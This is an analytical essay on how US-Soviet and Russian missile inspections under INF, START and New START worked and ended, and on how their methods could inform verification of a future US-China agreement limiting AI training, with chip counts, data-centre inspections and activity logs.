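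Reciprocity is not always enough, either. Between the world wars, governments discussed limits on armies and air forces that would have required inspections in every country. Britain refused. Its stocks of war material were so low that the Admiralty thought they were adequate only as long as nobody else knew. If French inspectors had seen them, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the simple model's terms, *k* was greater than *v*, and the offer of equal access to French and German depots did not make up for that.

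Coe and Vaynman's account of the INF Treaty fits most of the record. The United States found that it could not accept its own proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections, and both sides settled for inspections that protected their most important secrets. The account's dates are less convincing. Coe and Vaynman place the proposal in the talks of 1980–83 and a move to narrower inspections in 1986, but Staples's overview dates the American proposal to inspect suspect sites to March 1987, only months before the United States backed down. The later date gives reciprocity a larger role, because American officials had tolerated the risk for as long as they expected Moscow to refuse.

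The strongest rival explanation to reciprocity is that the procedures limited how intrusive the inspections were. Inspectors carried tape measures, tried to answer narrow questions and looked at covered warheads for fifteen minutes. A host could tolerate such visits even if it gained little from inspecting the other side.

Reciprocity helped to produce these procedures, but hosts would have pressed for them anyway. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted thorough monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman note, no monitoring of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Iran had no right to inspect American facilities, but its fear of giving away targets was enough to narrow the rules. In the American and Soviet case, equal rights meant that the inspecting government wanted narrow rules too.

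### Gorbachev, satellites and unwanted missiles

Equal rights alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only under Gorbachev, since NATO had proposed equal rights in 1979. Drawing on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, Coe and Vaynman write that Soviet political leaders came to believe the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders therefore lowered their estimate of *k*, expecting that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would do little to change the balance of power.

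Gorbachev's leadership helps explain why inspections began, but not why they continued after he lost power in December 1991. Russia kept admitting American inspectors until March 2020, mostly under Vladimir Putin, except during a gap between START and New START. By then both governments had run the system for years and knew what burdens it placed on them.

According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to SALT I in 1972 because satellites had improved enough to check the result without inspectors. Satellites could not do the same for mobile missiles. If they had been enough, neither government would have had much reason to let foreign officers onto its bases. But satellites did make large-scale cheating risky under both INF and START, which probably made each government more willing to accept a few inspections a year instead of a search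 of the whole country.

The inspections may also have worked because neither country much wanted the missiles, although Staples's overview credits the INF Treaty to "US persistence and Alliance solidarity." By January 1985 the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers. NATO was installing American missiles in Europe in response, with 102 of a planned 572 in place at the end of 1984. The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving, and came back in March 1985.

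The agency is American and is praising American policy, but its point about bargaining is sound. Before the deployment, the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe to give up. The Soviet Union had a reason to accept the treaty even if it still valued the SS-20, because the treaty also removed American missiles within range of Soviet territory. Maurer (2018) argues more generally in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements simultaneously served disarmament, stability and each side's search for advantage. The INF Treaty fits this description.

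The argument about unwanted missiles is stronger for the later INF inspections, when teams were visiting bases that no longer had INF missiles. Each side risked little by admitting inspectors to these bases and would have lost little if it could no longer inspect the other's. The argument is weak for START, because both countries admitted inspectors to bases with missiles they meant to keep for decades.

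### New START and the end of inspections

New START provides the hardest test of reciprocity, because inspections under it stopped while the treaty was still in force.

Both countries seem to have used almost all the inspections New START allowed them in its first nine years. Each could make 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine years. The State Department's total in February 2023 was 328, all from before the pandemic. The other four could have taken place in the first weeks of the treaty's tenth year, which began in February 2020. Russia appears to have left INF inspections unused in the 1990s, but it evidently thought New START inspections were worth making.

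In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the pandemic. The pause was easy to accept because each side gave up its access and was spared visits in return, but restarting inspections was harder. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause. On 8 August it told Russia it wanted to carry out an inspection, and within a day Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection.

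Its stated reason was unequal access. According to the Russian foreign ministry, American visa and travel restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine prevented Russian inspectors from flying to the United States, while Americans coming to Russia faced no similar restrictions (JURIST, *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*, 2022). If this was true, *v* had fallen to zero for Russia, which would have had to admit American inspectors without being able to send its own. The model predicts a refusal in that case.

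There are good reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. A State Department spokesman said that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) says that Russia last announced an inspection on 25 February 2020, before the pause. Without a new request, nobody could know whether the United States would have let the team in.

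The legal basis was also doubtful. New START allowed temporary exemptions from inspection, and Russia used that clause to close every missile and submarine base in the country to inspectors at once. The United States argued that the exemptions were for particular conditions at particular facilities, and Russia had named none. The earlier START treaty had confined its open-ended exemption to air bases.

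The treaty's joint commission was the obvious place to deal with visas and flights, but Russia called off its November 2022 meeting four days beforehand, citing the state of relations with Washington. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would not resume participation unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

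Issuing visas would not have met either condition. The complaint about unequal access gave Russia a respectable legal argument, and some officials may have believed it, but by early 2023 the war was the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that governments must be open to an agreement in principle before its enforcement can matter. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States has aims opposed to those of Russia and China. This overstates the case, since Soviet and American aims were also opposed when the first inspectors arrived in 1988.

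### The American countermeasures

The United States retaliated slowly and in stages. For seven months after the refusal, it kept complying with the treaty and said it would admit Russian inspectors. When Russia failed to deliver its half-yearly data on 30 March 2023, the United States withheld its own, though it published the overall totals in May. On 1 June it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of US missiles. It also revoked the Russian inspectors' visas and the standing clearances for their aircraft, and said it would not provide flight-test data.

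The State Department said these steps were proportionate, reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance. The steps kept the two countries' rights balanced but did not change Russia's policy. The threat to end access put little pressure on a government that had not asked for an inspection in more than three years.

American openness may have weakened the threat as well. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the United States thought its open society put it at a disadvantage, because Moscow could learn much without inspectors. Russia still had American budgets, newspapers and satellite images to draw on, while the United States had fewer substitutes for what it lost in Russia. But this disadvantage was long-standing, and Russia had apparently used its full quota until 2020, so American openness cannot explain the timing of the refusal.

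Some cooperation continued. Both countries said they would stay within the treaty's limits, and the United States kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises under separate 1980s agreements.

### Limits without inspections

The three years after the suspension give some idea of how useful the inspections had been. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. Russia could have exceeded the limit by adding a couple of warheads to a single missile.

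The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, though it added that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. When inspections were still taking place, a U.S. team arriving at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile carried and picked one missile to check, up to ten times a year. The department called the lost measures "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance but conceded that they would not have removed all uncertainty.

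Schneider reports that the department went further in 2026 and said Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's limits more than once. He suggests that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western analysts estimate. Without inspections, outsiders cannot rule out some hidden growth, but the department's finding for 2024 makes a large excess of deployed warheads that year unlikely. Satellites and other intelligence seem to have been enough to rule out a large build-up but not a small one, which is roughly what supporters of inspections had always said.

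New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. This arrangement relies on reciprocity without inspectors, so each government has to judge from its own intelligence whether the other is keeping to the limits, and a mistaken judgement could end it.

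Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the United States is still not negotiating with Russia or China.

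China has less reason than Russia to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Equal inspection quotas could also expose a larger share of China's smaller force, just as they exposed a larger share of the United States' shorter list of INF sites. China had long refused to negotiate until the other two made deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement before the summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but he did not offer to admit inspectors either.

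The United States and Russia have not inspected each other's nuclear bases since March 2020, the longest gap since INF inspections began in July 1988.

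## What a US–China agreement on AI could take from these inspections

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on any limit that an inspector could check. During Xi's state visit to the United States in late September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for messages about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

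The official American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Neither passage mentions inspections. A few days earlier, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. His proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

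Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

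Inspectors could do little to check such a promise. They could visit a command post and look at its computers, but they could not tell whether an officer would have to approve a strike in wartime. Russian inspectors would have had the same trouble with the software of the American launcher in Romania.

Neither government appears to have publicly proposed inspecting the other's AI facilities. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

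### Proposals that borrow from INF and START

Researchers have gone much further than the governments, and most of their proposals concern training, the long computation that produces an AI model. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, so a limit on training could start with the chips and buildings, which an inspector can see.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied INF, START and New START alongside nuclear test bans and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI training would be no harder than problems governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. Someone would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what their owners do with them. Governments should also start with a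 small, incomplete system they could expand quickly, much as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems and counts one allegation of a serious secret violation of the three missile treaties, which concerned the 9M729 missile. This overstates the inspections' success, because inspectors played no part in finding either the 9M729 or the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. An AI agreement that copied these inspections would also miss facilities that were abroad or unlisted.

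*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Five, including satellites and customs records, need no access. Three are on-site inspections, at data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers, and two rely on features built into the chips. According to a note to one of the paper's diagrams, inspectors at a data centre probably could not detect forbidden training unless its chips kept some kind of activity log.

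A companion paper, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), uses START as one of five case studies. It concludes that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification, and that governments would accept more openness the greater the danger they saw.

More ambitious plans followed in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) urged the American government to set up a project to invent new monitoring devices and adapt older methods, including on-site inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this research must begin early, because some of it has to happen in sequence and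 will take a long time.

The newest paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026), has Chinese and Western authors. It discusses how to turn broad aims into specific claims that the other side can check. It considers three approaches, based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, but does not claim that any is ready. The methods vary in maturity, and the two countries would still have to find arrangements that both could accept.

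Others doubt that arms control is the right model. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked about it at a Washington event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

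The lack of data is the weaker of these reasons, because the INF Treaty was reached despite a similar problem. American agencies disagreed widely about the number of SS-20s, and the official Soviet figure came from the treaty itself. The disagreement about risks is more serious, since nobody will let inspectors into a data centre to prevent a danger they do not believe in.

There are some signs of agreement about the danger. According to an article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (amodo) reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an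 October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. However, these are the views of scholars, companies and voters, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, which is hard to combine with a limit on training.

### Missiles and chips compared

The table sets the main elements of the INF and START inspections beside their nearest counterparts for AI.

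| INF and START | Possible counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declared site, such as a missile base | Large data centre | A data centre gives off heat and needs a large power supply |
| Item of inspection, such as a missile | AI chip | Chips are numerous and have many lawful uses |
| Size criterion | Number of chips, or amount of power, above which a site must be declared | The owner can divide chips among smaller sites |
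| Listed factories open to suspect-site inspections | Chip plants and formerly declared data centres | Many of the important plants are in other countries |
| Nine hours to reach the site | The same | The host can stop or move a computation in minutes |
| Ban on moving missiles off the site | Ban on removing chips, deleting logs or changing workloads | Satellites cannot see a deletion |

The comparison is most encouraging for large data centres, which give off a great deal of heat, whereas a hidden SS-20 gave off none. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging especially promising for finding such sites. They also list ways to defeat it, such as building underground, pumping the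 heat into a lake or putting the data centre inside a power plant, but each of these takes more effort than hiding a missile launcher in a barn.

Counting chips would be more like START than INF. Nobody proposes to ban AI chips, so an inspector who found some would have to compare them with a declared total. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip an identifying number in a registry and auditing chips at random, an idea similar to START's serial numbers for mobile missiles. As with New START's numbers, inspectors would discover an unregistered chip only if it was somewhere they checked.

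Each government would therefore need to account for chips already sold. The SS-23 affair suggests asking how many chips of each type a country has made or bought and where each one went, as well as how many it has now. It also shows the danger of covering only two countries' territory. An agreement that opened only sites in China and the United States would miss training that either country ran abroad. Chinese companies, for example, can rent computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia or the Gulf, and the American Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in November.

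A threshold on computing power is easier to evade than the size criterion was, because computing power can be divided among sites, whereas a missile stage has a fixed length and is useless as a weapon if cut in half. If the parties had to declare every site with more than 10,000 chips, an owner with 100,000 could put about 9,100 in each of eleven buildings and declare none of them. Training one model across eleven buildings is slower and harder, but possible with fast enough connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore examines limits on how quickly chips can exchange data, and finds such limits relatively promising.

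A small site can also make up for its size by running for longer. Belfield noted in 2024 that regulators had begun to treat training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more as deserving extra scrutiny. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days, and an undeclared site with 10,000 chips would reach it in about 290. Using the smaller site would delay a cheater but would not stop the run.

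The threshold would also become outdated as methods improved. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would permit models with abilities that used to require twice that much. By contrast, the negotiators of 1987 could record the dimensions of an SS-20 and rely on them for thirteen years.

Chip plants could suit foreign monitors like those once stationed at Votkinsk and Magna, because production is concentrated. By Belfield's count, only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade. However, factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. The INF Treaty needed the consent of five American allies before Soviet officers could enter bases in their countries, but Chinese monitors at a Taiwanese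 plant would need the consent of a government that Beijing does not recognise.

START listed facilities for suspect-site inspection based on what they could do, and an AI agreement could list chip plants and closed data centres on the same basis. A closed data centre may keep its power line and cooling system, so its owner could refill it with chips within weeks. Occasional visits to closed data centres, like the three a year that START allowed to formerly declared facilities, would be an inexpensive safeguard against this.

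### A data centre on the INF clock

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips, to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations before it starts, and to copy the INF timetable for inspections. An American team wants to visit a Chinese site declared to hold 100,000 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers.

| Time | Step | What the host could still do |
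|---|---|---|
| 18:00 Monday | China receives notice that a team is coming | Stop or move computations and remove chips at any site |
| 14:00 Tuesday | The team, now in Beijing, names the site | Clear out as much as possible in the next hour |
| 15:00 Tuesday | Ban on removing chips takes effect | Change the workload and edit records, unless the ban covers these too |
| 23:00 Tuesday | The team reaches the site | Give the chips ordinary work to do |
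| Midnight Tuesday | The briefing ends and the search begins | Answer questions |
| Midnight Wednesday | The inspection ends | Resume the earlier work |

This timetable works fairly well for the chips themselves. If fifty crews each needed 15 minutes to disconnect a server and load it on a truck, they could remove 200 servers, holding 1,600 chips, in the hour after the Americans named the site. That is less than two per cent of the total. In the 20 hours before the naming, the crews could have removed 4,000 servers, but the host would not have known which site to empty, so it would have had to do the same at every site with something to hide, each time a team announced itself.

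Computations can be moved much faster than missiles. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second, the host could send the whole model to another city in 160 seconds. Moving a half-finished training run would mean sending several times as much data, which would still take well under an hour. Cutting the notice from nine hours to two would therefore do little to stop the host from moving a computation before inspectors arrived.

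At the site, the ten inspectors could borrow a method from the IAEA, whose inspectors, as Baker describes, take quick measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. The Americans could walk the halls counting servers, then choose some at random for the escorts to open. Five pairs, each checking six servers an hour, would check 360 in 12 hours. If one per cent of the servers contained a more powerful chip than the host had declared, the team would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten servers did, the chance would be about 25 per cent, but ten servers would add almost nothing to the computing power of a site this size.

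The team could roughly check the chip count against the site's electricity use. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site should draw about 150 megawatts when busy. The host could switch off hidden chips for the visit, so the team would want the meter readings for the past several months. Wasil and colleagues expect such energy measurements to reveal only large violations.

An inspection team could leave with good evidence of how many chips the site held and of what type, but it would know very little about what they had been computing. An operator can use the same chips to train a new model in October and to answer customers' questions in November, and they look the same in both months. START allowed at most two data update inspections a year at any one site. Several forbidden 29-day training runs could start and finish between two such visits.

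### Finding out what the chips computed

INF inspectors could tell an SS-25 from a banned missile by counting neutrons, because both governments knew in advance what difference to look for. No one has yet shown that a comparably simple test could distinguish permitted from forbidden computation at a rival's data centre.

The activity logs that Wasil and colleagues mention are one candidate. A system might work as follows:

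1. At random intervals, each chip records a fingerprint of the data in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if any of the data change, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
2. Every day, the host sends the new fingerprints to the other government, which cannot learn anything about the model from them.
3. During an inspection, the team picks a few fingerprints from past months.
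4. The host has to repeat that part of the declared computation on a sealed machine and obtain the same fingerprints.

The daily messages would serve the same purpose as the freeze on vehicles. A host that deleted its records after learning that inspectors were coming would gain nothing, since the other side would already have their fingerprints. The freeze would need to cover only the last day's work.

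This would fail if the chips recorded false fingerprints from the start. The United States would have to trust logs from Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust logs from Nvidia's. In the INF talks, the equipment was simple enough for each side to examine at the airport, but nobody can find hidden functions in a modern chip by looking at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys devices that could be placed outside the chip, such as taps on the network cables and tamper-resistant enclosures. It also covers cryptographic proofs that a computation followed the rules, which need not reveal the model or its data. Someone would still have to build the taps, but two suspicious governments could inspect a simple device together more easily than a chip.

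Belfield describes a cheaper and less intrusive check. An auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Like the missile inspections, the check reveals little, since the auditor learns only whether a chip was in use. But an honest owner's chips are also busy most of the time, so a slow response would only be a reason to ask further questions.

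Most of these tools need more development, and Wasil and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well some of the hardware would work in practice. Other measures could start sooner. American inspectors had the right to use neutron detectors at converted SS-20 bases for a year before anyone took the benchmark readings. An AI agreement could likewise begin with chip counts, provided that neither government treated a correct count as proof of compliance with the training rules.

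### Equal rights for unequal rivals

Reciprocity would be harder to arrange than it was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had roughly comparable forces. China has less access to advanced chips than the United States. The best it can buy under American licences is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

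A freeze on computing capacity would lock in the American lead, so China would have little reason to sign it. An equal ceiling set near China's level would require the United States to make almost all the cuts. The INF Treaty is a precedent for unequal cuts, but the Soviet Union made the larger cuts in exchange for the removal of American missiles that could reach its territory. China would have to offer the United States something of similar value.

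Chip counts would also be a poor guide to which country was ahead. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by China Daily, found in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. A limit on chips would not restrict whatever had allowed Chinese developers to narrow the gap using less advanced hardware.

The inspections themselves are easier to balance. Suppose the United States declared 30 data centres and China declared 10. If each side had ten visits a year, American inspectors could see every Chinese site, but Chinese inspectors could see only a third of the American sites. The parties could instead let each side visit half of the other's sites, which would give China 15 visits and the United States five. The number of INF baseline inspections also depended on the number of sites. China might still refuse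 in order to keep a rival from seeing how little it had, as Britain did between the world wars.

Private companies own most of the American sites that an AI agreement would cover. The same issue divided Washington in 1987, but Martin Marietta and Aerojet later had to open plants to inspectors. Those companies depended on the Pentagon for business, while a data centre may be running software for thousands of customers, some of them foreign. The government would probably need a new law or new contract terms to require access. Belfield proposes that companies should have to accept oversight to get large numbers of advanced chips, which would affect perhaps five to ten companies.

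Closing the hypothetical 100,000-chip site for a 24-hour inspection would cost its owner $4.8 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Taking only the 360 sampled servers out of use for ten minutes each would cost about $960. The real cost would be between these figures, because chips that are training a model work in step, and removing one server can stall the others. Baker roughly estimated that the direct costs of inspecting computing-intensive AI development in data centres would be similar to or lower than those of IAEA inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

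Companies would worry more about their secrets. States without nuclear weapons had the same fear in the 1960s, when they expected IAEA inspections to put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, which Baker's sources describe as critical. Equal inspections in the United States and China would offer similar reassurance, although companies in third countries would escape them. Baker also cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking what its inspectors learned. But IAEA inspectors work for an international agency, while INF and START inspectors worked for the other side's government, which valued them partly for what they happened to notice.

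Former American officials have openly recommended the current talks on these grounds, telling Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read these remarks too. The danger is also greater than it was at a missile base, because the hypothetical two-terabyte model would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, whereas no American monitor could have carried an SS-25 out of Votkinsk.

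The best way to protect company secrets is to keep inspectors away from the data. Inspectors who count servers and read serial numbers need no connection to the network, and escorts could search them for electronics on the way in and out. This works well for counting chips, but checking what the chips computed means handling logs or repeating parts of a training run, which brings inspectors much closer to a company's most sensitive information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges two further risks: someone could use verification tools to do harm, and research on them could serve as a guide for cheaters. Unless the technical methods improve, the two governments may be able to accept only the least informative inspections, such as chip counts.

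The United States and China would also be starting with almost no experience of inspecting each other. Before the INF Treaty, American and Soviet officers had observed each other's military exercises under the Stockholm agreement, and their governments had been negotiating about nuclear weapons for two decades. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could cause problems even in the current talks.

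Several specialists therefore want to begin with smaller steps. Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. At the October event, he argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested "selective sharing" of information about incidents, some of it already public. Both ideas would work without inspectors and would bring together engineers and officials who might later have to agree on what counts as a chip or a training run.

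The next step could be a trial visit. Belfield's plan for an international agency includes trial inspections of data centres. Each government could volunteer one ageing commercial data centre with no secret work in it, let the other side's team count the chips, and then discuss with the other side what went wrong. In 2005 a three-day American demonstration at Kings Bay helped settle an argument over a missile cover. A similar exercise with servers would commit neither country to a limit and would show whether Chinese and American officers could sign the same report.
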